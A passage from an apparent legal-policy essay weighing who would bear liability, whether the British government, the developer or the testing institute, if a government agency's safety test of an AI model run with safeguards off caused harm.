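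The people who run the project could sue the British government, which has been open to most tort claims since 1947, but they would normally have to show that one of its employees was careless. A strict liability rule that covers only developers, like the CLAIM Act's, would make the company that built the model liable for harm from a test that the institute, a government agency, had set up and chosen to run with safeguards off. Under a rule like Hawley and Murphy's, the institute would be the operator and the company the developer, and a court could examine what each of them knew. But a fine on the institute would only move public money between departments, and a prosecutor might hesitate to charge officials whose job is to find out whether the model is dangerous.
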